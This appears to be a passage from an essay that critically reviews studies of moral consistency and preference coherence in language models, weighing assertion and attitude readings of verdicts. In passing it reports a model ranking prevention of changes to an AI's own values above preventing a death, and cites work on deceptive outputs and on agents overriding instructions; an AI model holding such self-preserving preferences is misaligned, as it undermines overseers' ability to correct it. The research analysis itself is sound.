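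Gu and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which averages 0.70 for GPT-4.1 and 0.42 for Gemini. They infer that context affects GPT-4.1's internal reasoning more deeply, but they calculate both measures from the models' choices, so neither is evidence about internal reasoning. The divergence becomes very large when a model never chooses a principle in general but makes specific choices that fit it. Its size then depends mainly on a constant of 0.001 that the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero.

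The term "revealed preference" is also too strong. A shopper who says she prefers organic milk but buys the cheaper kind has spent money on one and gone without the other. The models only answered more questions, this time about imaginary situations, so their specific answers are arguably stated preferences as well.

The researchers had to leave out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions on average, though it gave verdicts on specific situations. They count this among the "alignment inconsistencies" that deserve attention. But deciding cases without endorsing a general principle is not inconsistent. Many people are sure it would be wrong to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway tram but have no view on whether utilitarianism is true.

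### An exception needs a relevant difference

When a model endorses a principle but departs from it in a particular case, a scorer can check whether a morally relevant difference explains the departure. If so, the model has made an exception to the principle; otherwise, its verdicts are inconsistent.

Cognitivists can defend this criterion easily, since almost all of them accept that two acts can't differ in wrongness unless they differ in some other way. The criterion needs more defence on the attitude reading, because someone who wants tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday doesn't have to point to a relevant difference between the days. But Hare, who thought that moral judgments prescribe conduct instead of describing it, argued that anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to condemning every relevantly similar act. If he is right, moral attitudes differ from tastes in this way, and the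 criterion applies on both readings.

Gu and colleagues print several of GPT's answers, and whether these conflict depends on the details. GPT agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then said that a driverless car should swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people. The researchers count the last answer as a deviation from utilitarianism. But GPT had agreed only that one person may be sacrificed for five, and a second victim is plainly relevant. GPT didn't violate the principle it had accepted, though it may have drawn the line in an odd place.

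In another case, GPT agreed that employees should be paid according to their contribution. The researchers then asked why someone who contributes 5% less than others insists on equal bonuses. GPT answered that a colleague did so to maximize his pay, but that "you" did so because performance is hard to measure. Neither answer is a judgment about how people should be paid, so neither violates the principle. Still, the difference is closer to hypocrisy in the ordinary sense than anything in the 2024 study, because GPT gave its own role the more flattering motive.

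In the third case, GPT chose between dating partners. Answering as Peter, who is attractive and earns $80,000, it preferred a very attractive woman with a lower income to an average-looking woman with a higher one. Answering as Kate, who has the same looks and income, it preferred the higher-earning man. Asked to explain Kate's choice, GPT said that an attractive, financially stable person might value stability and compatibility. But Peter is just as attractive and financially stable, so this can't explain why the choices differ. GPT didn't mention gender, the only difference between Peter and Kate.

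The reason a model offers has to be relevant and apply in one case but not the other, and the verdict has to depend on it. Researchers can check this by changing only the feature the model cites and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### A kidnapping in four versions

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 of the ambiguous dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' MoralChoice dataset and used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each. They tried to change only features that affect people's moral judgments. In each dilemma, one action breaks a moral rule, such as "do not kill". In one, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

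| Version | Change to the story |
|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Killing the leader could also prevent innocent deaths and further crimes |
| Emotional | A recording carries the hostages' screams and pleas for help |
| Relational | The hostages are your family |

They tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and averaged the results over question forms and option orders. Most models usually followed the rule in the original dilemmas, and nearly all became more willing to break it in the variations, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The consequentialist variation had the largest effect on average.

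The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. They became 8 points more willing to break the rule in the consequentialist variation, 11 in the emotional one and 12 in the relational one. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift their verdicts in the same places as people did.

A shift of 10 points often leaves a model's usual verdict unchanged. Sauter and Schirmer also acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant changes, such as adding a sentence about the weather, so some of the shift might come from adding any text at all. Added text alone perhaps is unlikely to explain most of the shift, since small irrelevant edits barely affected verdicts in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, though that study used other models and dilemmas.

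The three changes also differ in how well they justify a new verdict. The researchers intended to keep the consequences fixed, but preventing further crimes is a new benefit, and almost everyone would count it in favour of killing the leader. The screams make the hostages' fear more vivid, but any reader of the original could have assumed they were frightened. A model that changes its verdict because of the screams is probably responding to how the case is described, unless it takes them as a sign that the hostages are in more immediate danger.

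The family version is harder to score because readers will disagree about whether the same two answers are inconsistent. Many people think that we may do things for our own children that we may not do for strangers, so they will see an exception. Strict utilitarians will see an inconsistency, because they think a stranger's life matters just as much.

### Who decides what is relevant

If scorers decide, they build their own moral views into the consistency score. A utilitarian scorer would mark down every model that favours family, but a scorer who believes in special duties to relatives wouldn't.

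Scorers could instead rely on surveys of the public, but these only show which differences affect people's judgments, and don't establish which ones should. Sauter and Schirmer warn against treating human judgment as the ideal, and 86% of their participants had a European cultural background. They add that the right amount of sensitivity to such differences may depend on the job. A legal system should perhaps treat identical cases the same way however they are described, while a personal assistant might reasonably give weight to its user's relationships.

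This is partly a practical choice for developers. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers could weaken or strengthen the effect of each kind of variation by adjusting the model's internal activations as it answered. Doing so lowered its scores on general benchmarks by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

The fairest way to test a model's consistency may be to compare its verdicts with its own stated principles. Before presenting any kidnapping case, researchers could ask in a separate conversation whether it matters, in deciding whether to kill a kidnapper, that the hostages are one's own family. If the model answers no but reliably gives different verdicts for family and strangers, its verdicts conflict with its stated principle, and utilitarians and their critics can agree on that. Asking in advance also prevents the model from inventing a difference afterwards to justify its verdicts. Researchers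 should then check that it treats the same difference in the same way in other dilemmas.

The test doesn't work if the model doesn't answer the general question, as was often the case with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also can't show whether the model's standards are good. A model that says a victim's nationality matters, and judges every case accordingly, would pass even though its moral standard is wrong.

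## Testing preferences for coherence instead of sentences for consistency

Researchers can look for conflicts in a model's values without treating its answers as true or false. They ask it to choose between pairs of options and check whether the choices fit together. If a customer prefers tea to coffee and coffee to cocoa, we expect her to prefer tea to cocoa, whether or not "tea is better than coffee" states a fact.

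### Preferences that go in a circle

Write x ≻ y for a preference for x over y. A person's preferences are transitive if, for any three options,

x ≻ y and y ≻ z together imply x ≻ z

Suppose Maria is choosing between three flats. She prefers the one by the park to the one near her office, the one near her office to the one with a garden, and the one with a garden to the one by the park. Her preferences form a cycle:

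park ≻ office ≻ garden ≻ park

None of these preferences is false, but whichever flat Maria takes, she would rather have another. Wasson and colleagues mention a classic argument against such preferences, the "money pump". If Maria would pay £10 to swap any flat for one she prefers, she can pay for three swaps and end up in her first flat, £30 poorer. She could avoid this by refusing to trade, so the argument doesn't show that she will lose money. But she still can't use these preferences to choose a flat. Baker and Woods count clashes between preferences as B-type inconsistencies.

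A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent. If the preferences are also transitive, they rank all the options, possibly with ties. We can then give each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, and this assignment is a utility function.

A model that made every choice at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples on average, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Researchers can compare a model's actual rate of cycles with this baseline.

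### What a ranking leaves out

Preferences are attitudes, and cognitivists and expressivists agree that people have them. A scorer who finds a cycle in a model's preferences can therefore report a conflict of attitudes without deciding between the two views. But the scorer has to treat the model's answer as a choice, because "Which would you prefer?" is literally a request for a report, which can be false.

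Moral verdicts contain more information than a ranking. Suppose two people both rank giving £100 to famine relief above giving £10, and giving £10 above giving nothing. One thinks all three are permitted and the largest gift is generous, while the other thinks giving less than £100 is wrong. Their rankings are identical, so no set of choices among the three options would reveal the disagreement.

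To infer which acts are permissible from a ranking, we need a premise about how high a permissible act must rank. Strict utilitarians hold that the best available act is required and every other act is wrong, but many people reject that premise. Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two violations was worse, so their results can't show whether a model treats either violation as permissible.

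We also can't define disapproval of something as a preference that it not happen. Most couples prefer that it not rain on their wedding day, but they don't disapprove of rain. A man might prefer that his neighbour not paint her house orange and still think she has every right to.

A model could therefore have perfectly transitive preferences and still call the same act both "wrong" and "not wrong". Preference tests apply part of the attitude reading, but they don't replace comparing verdicts.

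### Utility scores for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models on pairs drawn from about 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allowed only "A" or "B". They usually gave each model the same prompt ten times, and they averaged over both option orders.

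Models don't always make the same choice twice, so the researchers fitted a random-utility model. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one choice to the next around a fixed average. If μ(x) is the average utility of outcome x and σ²(x) is its variance, and the variation is normal and independent for each outcome, then the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

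Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If two outcomes have the same average, z is 0 and the probability is 0.5. If μ(x) is 1, μ(y) is 0 and both variances are 0.5, z is 1 and the model chooses x 84% of the time. With the same averages but variances of 2, z falls to 0.5 and the model chooses x only 69% of the time.

The researchers fitted an average utility and a variance for each option to each model's choices, then tested the fit on pairs they had left out. The fit improved with scale, and cyclic preferences fell to below 1% of triples in the largest models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

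A rate below 1% is far below the 25% that coin tosses would give. But the outcomes differ so much that a model could rank many of the triples correctly using a few simple rules, such as that disasters are worse than gifts. Options that are harder to compare would test transitivity better.

The evidence for completeness is weaker. The researchers measured it partly by how decisively models chose, and found that larger models were more decisive. But by their own definition, a model that is indifferent between two options can still have complete preferences. Forced choices can also make a model appear to have a preference, as *Mind the Gap* showed.

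### Why a utility function comes cheap

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that philosophers often regard utility representations as too easy to obtain to show much. Anyone with complete and transitive preferences over a fixed list of options has a utility function, because we can number the options from worst to best. That function may not help us predict what the person would choose if the options changed.

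A model that always chose the description with more words would have transitive preferences, with word count as its utility function. That function would correctly predict its choice on every pair that researchers left out. But the model would choose without regard to poverty or asteroids, and rewording the descriptions could reverse its choices.

Despite the objection, a good fit is informative, since a model that chose at random wouldn't get one. *Utility Engineering* also reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had similar utilities across seven languages and several phrasings, so they were unlikely to be choosing by a rule as crude as word count.

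But recent models do so well on this kind of test that it barely distinguishes them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices in four areas, including religion and policy. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the remaining choices on average, and the small Qwen3.5-9B did about as well as the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2. The title refers to a gap between such utilities and behaviour. That gap matters if value judgments are read as attitudes, because something that never influences behaviour hardly counts as a preference.

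Models can also choose coherently between pairs of options but incoherently from longer lists. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models choosing between investments had transitivity rates of 95.7% to 100%. Yet they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option shouldn't change how someone compares the first two.

### Is the remaining inconsistency random?

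A random-utility model attributes any choice that goes against the fitted ranking to chance. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests this assumption on seven open-weight language models. If every option were equally noisy, a language model that usually chose x over y and y over z should choose x over z at least as reliably as it made either of those choices. The language models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and option order stayed the same.

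For example, when GPT-OSS-20B had to choose whom a runaway car should kill, it chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

The formula in *Utility Engineering* gives each outcome its own variance instead of assuming equal noise, so it allows some violations of this rule. But it doesn't allow cycles like this one, because P(x ≻ y) is greater than one half only if μ(x) is greater than μ(y), and no three numbers can form a cycle in which each is greater than the next.

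Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model mixes several rankings, each of them transitive. Suppose it uses each of these a third of the time:

x ≻ y ≻ z

y ≻ z ≻ x

z ≻ x ≻ y

Suppose a model makes each choice using one of three rankings, picked at random with equal probability: x over y over z, y over z over x, or z over x over y. It will then choose x over y, y over z, and z over x two-thirds of the time each. The same cycle can occur when three people with sensible preferences vote. A mixture of rankings often predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did, and Chawla and colleagues suggest that each ranking may represent a different system of values.

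The models also broke the rule on factual questions about which of two cities had more people. OLMo 3 7B's answers about cities corresponded to a mixture of about 4.9 rankings, compared with 2.4 for the moral dilemmas. Different values can't explain inconsistent answers about population, which casts doubt on the idea that the rankings for the moral dilemmas reflect different values. Those rankings might instead reflect different rules of thumb or gaps in what the model knows.

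Wasson and colleagues found less evidence of mixtures. They had 60 sets of choices, one for each combination of model, severity and sentence order, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. In 36 sets, a single ranking predicted which option the model favoured in every pair, though the preference was often slight. Random choices would produce a complete ranking of the seven moral principles in only about one set in 400, so the models' choices had a lot of structure despite the order effects.

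### One hundred ladders

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences extend to new options. They started with statements from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each by changing one relevant property. With the original in the middle, these versions formed a seven-step ladder. The instructions gave the example of an electricity generator that ranges from poor to excellent. Human reviewers picked out 35 ladders for revision, GPT-5.5 audited all 146, and the researchers kept 100.

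They compared every step of every ladder with the same 30 statements. The model chose between each step and statement 20 times, ten in each option order, which comes to about 420,000 choices per model. For one ladder and one comparison statement, the results form a curve of seven win rates, where the win rate is the share of the 20 choices that went to the ladder step. The curve passes the test of strict monotonicity if it never falls:

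p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ p₃ ≤ p₄ ≤ p₅ ≤ p₆ ≤ p₇

This requirement follows from transitivity. If a model prefers the fourth step to the comparison statement, and the fifth step to the fourth, it should also prefer the fifth step to the comparison statement. Otherwise, its preferences form a cycle.

Each model produced 3,000 curves. The table shows the percentage that passed and the percentage with a statistically significant trend for the six models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer.

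| Model | Never falls: no reasoning | Never falls: reasoning | Trend: no reasoning | Trend: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |

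Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, that coherence doesn't grow with scale, and that reasoning improves it. Within the GPT-5.4 family, Mini does better than the larger standard model both with and without reasoning, and Nano with reasoning does better than the standard model without it. These results don't refute the finding in *Utility Engineering* that larger models have fewer cycles, because that paper used a different measure and a much wider range of models. Reasoning doesn't always help, as GLM-4.5's score fell by almost nine percentage points with it.

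### How a curve fails

One choice out of 20 changes a win rate by 0.05. Suppose a model's win rates are

0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.45, 0.75, 0.90

This curve fails because of the fifth step, and it would have passed if the model had made one more choice the other way there. A fall in the win rate also doesn't always mean that the model's preferences form a cycle. If the rate drops from 0.90 to 0.85, the model still usually prefers both steps to the comparison statement.

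Ajayi and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their test is too strict, so they add two measures of trend. The first, isotonic R², measures how closely a curve follows the nearest curve that only rises or only falls. A perfect match scores 1, and the average across models is 0.93. The second, the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, checks whether the individual choices favour higher steps, and 77% of curves passed. The researchers infer that models respond to the steps but fail to keep them in order.

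These measures answer the worry that the steps meant nothing to the models, but they don't show that the falls are larger than chance would produce. The example above scores 0.997 on the first measure, whereas a model that rejects every step of a ladder except for one stray choice in the middle scores about 0.13. We therefore can't tell from the average how large the falls were. The researchers also define a measure that resamples the 20 choices to see whether a fall could be due to chance, but they don't report its results.

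Ajayi and colleagues also set the temperature to 0, so ten repetitions of a prompt give mostly the same answer, and the 20 choices are closer to two independent ones. This makes stray choices rarer, but the second trend measure then counts near-copies as separate evidence. A temperature of 0 can also exaggerate small falls, as it does small order effects. Ajayi and colleagues note that win rates were usually near 0 or 1 and describe the choices as decisive, but even weak preferences would produce such win rates at this temperature.

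Flat curves cause the opposite problem, because a model that rejects every step of a ladder passes. Rejecting every step can be reasonable, since no improvement to a generator would outweigh a nuclear war, but a flat curve doesn't show whether the model distinguishes the steps. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but only 58.0% of its curves had a significant trend, so at least 22% must have passed without one. Reasoning reduced the share of curves with a trend in all six models, so some of the improvement in the scores may come from flatter curves.

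### Who decides which step is better

A fall in the curve is a fault only if the higher step is better. Opus 4.6 wrote the steps, and GPT-5.5 checked them by choosing between pairs of steps, ranking all seven, and judging whether each step improved on the last in the intended respect. On that last check, GPT-5.5 clearly approved all six improvements in only nine of the 146 ladders. The researchers removed the 22 ladders that clearly failed it and kept the inconclusive ones if they passed the other checks. At least 91 of the final 100 ladders were therefore inconclusive on that check.

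Because 29 of the ladders are about American politics, two models' opinions are a shaky standard for what counts as better. But the researchers also asked most of the tested models to choose directly between steps of the same ladder, and these models agreed with the intended order 91% to 99% of the time. GPT-5.4 without reasoning agreed 99% of the time, yet 59% of its curves fell at some point. So it usually preferred the higher step when choosing directly, but sometimes favored that step less than the lower one when each was compared with the same statement.

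This is the study's best evidence of incoherence. It is weaker for models that made more mistakes, because a success rate like Nano's 96% includes many easy comparisons between distant steps. If all the errors Nano made when answering without reasoning were between neighbouring steps, it got about 15% of the neighbouring comparisons wrong.

The researchers also found that scores were lowest for religion and personal freedom, and suggest this is because models reproduce disagreements in their training data. These two categories contain only four ladders in total, too few to support that explanation.

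### Whose preferences are these?

In ordinary use, people seldom ask a model to compare two states of the world. They ask it to write something, and the preferences it shows may depend on what it is writing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same choices in five contexts. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video diary script. In the fifth, it got the question with no writing task.

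In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" and which has the higher life expectancy. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of tests, but paraphrasing the question did so in only 10%. *Utility Engineering*'s checks on phrasing therefore don't show that its results would hold in other contexts.

A second experiment used 50 outcomes from six areas and fitted separate utilities for each context. The overall order hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. That figure overstates the instability, because each outcome had ten pairs of contexts in which to change, and only 21.9% of all comparisons were significant.

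The trade-offs changed more. If one outcome has twice the utility of another, we can say the model values it twice as much. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest utility ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Some of this difference is probably noise, since the largest of five estimates will exceed the smallest even if context has no effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides one of the clearest examples. In the school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's own values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and none in the other contexts.

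If these are all the model's own preferences, they conflict. But a model writing a Reddit post may be choosing what a Reddit user would choose, not what it prefers itself. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

A researcher who pools rankings from different contexts could also find a cycle even if the ranking within each context is transitive, as with the three voters. To report an attitude conflict, the researcher needs a reason to attribute the rankings to a single holder.

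The bare question has this difficulty too. Several outcomes in *Utility Engineering* begin with "you", as in "You receive a kayak" or "You become a fry cook at McDonald's". A language model can't paddle a kayak or work in a kitchen, so its answers may reflect an imagined person's preferences. Researchers could ask each question twice, once about what the model would prefer and once about what most people would prefer. If the two sets of answers never differed, the fitted utilities would describe the model's predictions of people's preferences at least as well as any preferences of its own.

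## How the choice of reading changes what a study can conclude

Scorers have to choose between the assertion reading and the attitude reading because some pairs of answers are inconsistent on one reading but not on the other. Otherwise, they could count the inconsistent pairs without taking a position on metaethics.

The best reason to think they can do this is quasi-realism, a programme that the British philosopher Simon Blackburn began in the 1980s and that Gibbard later largely joined. Quasi-realists are expressivists, but they hold that expressivists may say almost everything about morality that their opponents say, including that some moral sentences are true and that some contradict others. Applied to scoring, the argument runs as follows:

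1. Someone who says that it is true that stealing is wrong says no more than that stealing is wrong.
2. Expressivists can say that stealing is wrong, so they can also say that this is true.
3. Two sentences are inconsistent if they can't both be true.
4. "Stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" can't both be true.
5. So these sentences are inconsistent, even if both express attitudes.
6. So a scorer should flag a model that accepts both, whichever reading is right.

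The first premise is minimalism about truth, also known as deflationism. Blackburn told Dall'Agnol (2002), in *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy*, that it helps him a great deal, because once he has explained what people do when they call stealing wrong, he can add "it's true that" without going beyond what they said. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that older expressivists like Ayer reject even "it is true that eating people is wrong". By contrast, some quasi-realists start by defending the use of "true" and find that much other realist talk then needs no separate defense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this route the fast track.

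The fourth premise needs more support. Schroeder complained that expressivists hadn't explained why disapproval is inconsistent with tolerance, and they can't answer him just by repeating that the sentences expressing these attitudes can't both be true.

### What it is to think two sentences inconsistent

In *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem*, Bex-Priestley and Gamester (2023) offer a way round this complaint. They start from hybrid expressivism, the view that a moral judgment combines an attitude with an ordinary belief. Suppose Connie thinks stealing is wrong. On a simple hybrid view, she disapproves of whatever fails to maximize well-being, and she believes that stealing fails to maximize it. If she decided that stealing is not wrong, she would still disapprove of whatever fails to maximize well-being, but she would believe that stealing maximizes it.

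Connie's old and new beliefs contradict each other in the ordinary way, and hybrid expressivists have claimed that this easily explains why the moral sentences are inconsistent. Bex-Priestley and Gamester think it doesn't. Suppose that stealing fails to maximize well-being, but that the correct moral theory is Kant's and it allows stealing. Connie's belief is then true, but her judgment that stealing is wrong is false. If the belief can be true without the judgment being true, a contradiction between two beliefs shows only that anyone who accepts both moral sentences at once has contradictory beliefs, not that the sentences contradict each other.

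They therefore suggest that expressivists explain what it is to think that "stealing is wrong" and "stealing is not wrong" are inconsistent, instead of trying to say what makes them inconsistent. To think this is to think that stealing can't be both wrong and not wrong. On one account, that means thinking that an ideal adviser couldn't accept both sentences. Calling an adviser ideal expresses approval of certain qualities, and nearly everyone would include having consistent beliefs about ordinary facts. Anyone who accepts both sentences has inconsistent beliefs of that kind, so no ideal adviser could accept both. People who value consistency about ordinary facts are therefore committed to thinking that the two sentences are inconsistent.

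The proposal has assumptions that critics may reject. It needs expressivists to have a workable account of what it is to think something impossible, and it won't persuade the few philosophers who accept some contradictions. It also moves from "we are committed to believing this" to "this is so". That step isn't valid in general, though Bex-Priestley and Gamester think it is less worrying if moral judgments don't represent the world.

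### How much the argument settles

If the proposal works, "wrong" and "not wrong" are inconsistent whether they are read as assertions or as attitudes. The proposal suits scorers particularly well because it concerns their own commitments, not the model's. A researcher who values consistent beliefs can call two sentences inconsistent regardless of what produced them.

The sixth step goes further, because a model can output two inconsistent sentences without accepting either. Hybrid expressivism gives another reason for caution. If on Monday Connie disapproved of acts that reduce well-being, and on Tuesday she disapproved of acts that break a promise, she could call the same act wrong on one day and not wrong on the other without contradictory beliefs. A model that appeals to suffering under one wording and to duty under another might be in a similar position.

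Quasi-realists still disagree with realists about what moral talk is for. Blackburn told Dall'Agnol that expressivists need a serious notion of representation, because "there's a table in this room" represents the world in a way that moral sentences don't. Golub's *Representation, Deflationism, and the Question of Realism* discusses and then criticizes a related proposal, that the two sides can agree about truth but explain moral meaning differently, realists by moral facts and expressivists by desire-like states. If there is such a difference, it affects what a researcher should look for after finding two opposed verdicts. On the assertion reading, the researcher should look for which verdict the model believes, if either, and on the attitude reading, for what the model favours, for instance by seeing what it does when it has to act.

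Finally, the argument covers only a sentence and its negation. Consistency evaluations also involve abstentions, dilemmas and mixed feelings, which the two readings may treat differently.

### One data set, five scores

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 moral questions, each in two equivalent wordings, and take one answer to each wording. The answers differ in 12 pairs. The researchers then repeat every prompt many times with the options in both orders, and sort the 12 pairs by what they find:

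| Two answers | Pairs that differ | Assertion | Assertion, no dilemmas | Attitude | Attitude, A-type only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong"; "not wrong" (stable) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Verdict follows the option order | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Must do it"; "must not do it" | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A verdict; no verdict | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Wrong overall"; "admirable in one respect" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
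| Score | 12% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 2% |

Counting every mismatch gives 12%. The other four scores leave out the three mismatches in which the verdict follows the option order, since the two wordings get the same answers once the order is balanced. These pairs still count towards the 100. The four scores also leave out the two abstentions, because giving no verdict neither denies nor opposes the earlier one. They leave out the last pair because an act can be wrong overall and admirable for its loyalty, and a person can disapprove of the act overall while admiring its loyalty.

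On the assertion reading, the two answers in each of the four stable pairs contradict each other, because the same act can't be both wrong and not wrong. Whether the two "must" pairs are also contradictions depends on whether real dilemmas are possible. If a doctor can be required both to tell a patient the truth and to keep it from him, both answers may be true and the score is 4%. If obligations can't conflict, it is 6%.

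Suppose that, on the attitude reading, "wrong" expresses disapproval, "not wrong" expresses tolerance, and "must" expresses being for doing the act. All six pairs are then attitude conflicts, because disapproval of an act conflicts with tolerance of it, and nobody can both do a thing and not do it. But the first four are B-type conflicts, which are between different attitudes, and a scorer who shares Schroeder's doubts may refuse to count them without an explanation. Only the two "must" pairs, which are A-type, would then count, and the score would be 2%.

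The meaning of "must" also affects the attitude scores. If "must" expresses being for blaming, as in Schroeder's example, the two attitudes are consistent and the 6% falls to 4%.

This example partly supports the quasi-realist. The two scores of 6% come from the same six flagged pairs, and the biggest drop, from 12% to 6%, comes from distinctions that scorers can make on either reading. But the scores of 4% and 2% have no flagged pairs in common. One scorer flags only pairs where the model says both "wrong" and "not wrong", and the other flags only pairs where it states conflicting obligations.

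This disagreement can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model produces one stable "wrong"/"not wrong" pair and four "must" pairs. A scorer who reads the answers as assertions and allows dilemmas gives it an inconsistency rate of 1%, against 4% for the first model. A scorer who counts only A-type conflicts gives it 4%, against 2% for the first model. The two scorers therefore disagree about which model is more consistent.

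### "The model contradicts itself"

Nokhiz and colleagues write that models fail to remain coherent with their own prior outputs, which suggests that a model had a view and then departed from it. This conclusion holds only if a speaker accepted both answers.

An experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows that varying answers don't always misreport an underlying choice. Researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. When they later asked for the choice, the answers varied across the ten options. Each run had the same text up to that point, and therefore the same model state, so the model hadn't made a particular choice in any of them. If a person's answers varied this way, the person could be lying about the choice or could have forgotten it. The model could keep to a choice once there was one. When the researchers wrote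 a specific secret choice into the context, the model gave that choice about 99.9% of its answer probability.

Similarly, a model that answers "acceptable" in one conversation and "not acceptable" in another may have had no verdict until it produced one. The analogy is limited because a number between one and ten is arbitrary, whereas training may well have given the model a firm tendency to condemn slavery. The four stable pairs in the invented data are better evidence of a contradiction than a single flip would be, because the model reliably gives each answer. The researchers would still need to show that the wordings are equivalent and that the model isn't just adapting to the asker.

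### "It has no values"

Few researchers put it this bluntly. One of the closest is *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026), which concludes that agents based on language models are not yet the kind of thing that alignment can meaningfully apply to.

The researchers put nine frontier models in three simulated jobs. In the first, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak and must decide whether to enter a code that stops it, despite instructions to wait for a legal review. In the second, an agent decides whether to sell a confused elderly customer an upgrade. In the third, an agent decides whether to tell a customer directly how a financial company uses personal data. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario and five levels of severity, and ran each combination 100 times. They recorded what the agent did, so their results don't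 depend on whether it asserts anything.

Changing only the wording shifted how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points at one level of severity. Chance can't explain a shift that large. For a model that took the action half the time, the standard error over 100 trials would be only 5 points, and the researchers also subtract this kind of noise from their stability measure. No model behaved coherently in all three jobs.

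But the 99 points are a maximum across many comparisons, and success in one scenario didn't predict success in another. We would expect this if models had settled values on some matters and not on others. Concluding that they have "no values" requires assuming that anything with values is consistent across all such situations.

Libert and colleagues also penalize indifference in one of their four measures. They mark a model down for lack of decisiveness if it takes the action about half the time, even though they designed each scenario so that either choice is defensible. An agent that regards both choices as fine has no reason to pick the same one every time. They reply, in effect, that such an agent is unpredictable, which is true, but it may still have values.

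They describe their approach as nearly free of moral assumptions, with one exception, that an agent should not choose an option that every party rejects. The approach arguably makes another, since deciding that five paraphrases preserve every morally relevant feature is partly a moral judgment.

### "It is unstable in what it knows"

Nokhiz and colleagues call their results evidence of "epistemic instability", meaning roughly that the model's knowledge is unreliable. On the usual view, people know something only if they believe it and it is true. A consistency score doesn't show that a model believes its answers or that they are true, and a model that switches from one guess to another hasn't lost any knowledge.

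Blackburn thinks that expressivists can talk about moral knowledge too, so this conclusion may not presuppose the assertion reading. In his view, claiming to know something signals that one no longer treats it as an open question. He told Dall'Agnol that he knows people shouldn't be unkind to children. He firmly believes that there should be a minimum wage, but he doesn't claim to know it, because an economist might change his mind.

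Researchers who accept this account should check whether a model hedges its verdicts. Suppose a model supports a minimum wage in one answer and opposes it in a later one, adding both times that evidence about jobs could change its answer. Its verdict changed, but neither answer presented the verdict as known. The charge of inconsistency would be much stronger if both answers had called the question settled. Most of the answers in Nokhiz and colleagues' study were hedged, so they give the charge little support.

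### "It cannot be trusted"

Whichever reading is correct, users have a reason to care about opposed verdicts. Suppose two sisters separately ask a chatbot whether to move their father into a care home against his wishes, and it tells one that they should and the other that they shouldn't. If these verdicts are assertions, at least one sister has received a false answer. If they express attitudes, the chatbot has encouraged the sisters to take opposite sides. If the verdict depended on how each sister ordered the options, they may now be quarrelling because of a detail neither would think important. In each case, neither sister could tell from her own answer what the other would be told.

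Nokhiz and colleagues cite an experiment in which ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others. The advice changed users' moral judgments, and users underestimated how much it had influenced them.

A researcher who wants to measure predictability should therefore not use any of the scores from 2% to 6%. In the invented data, users could receive opposed verdicts in nine of the 100 pairs: the four stable pairs, the two "must" pairs and the three whose verdicts follow option order. The two abstentions might also matter, since one user gets advice and the other doesn't.

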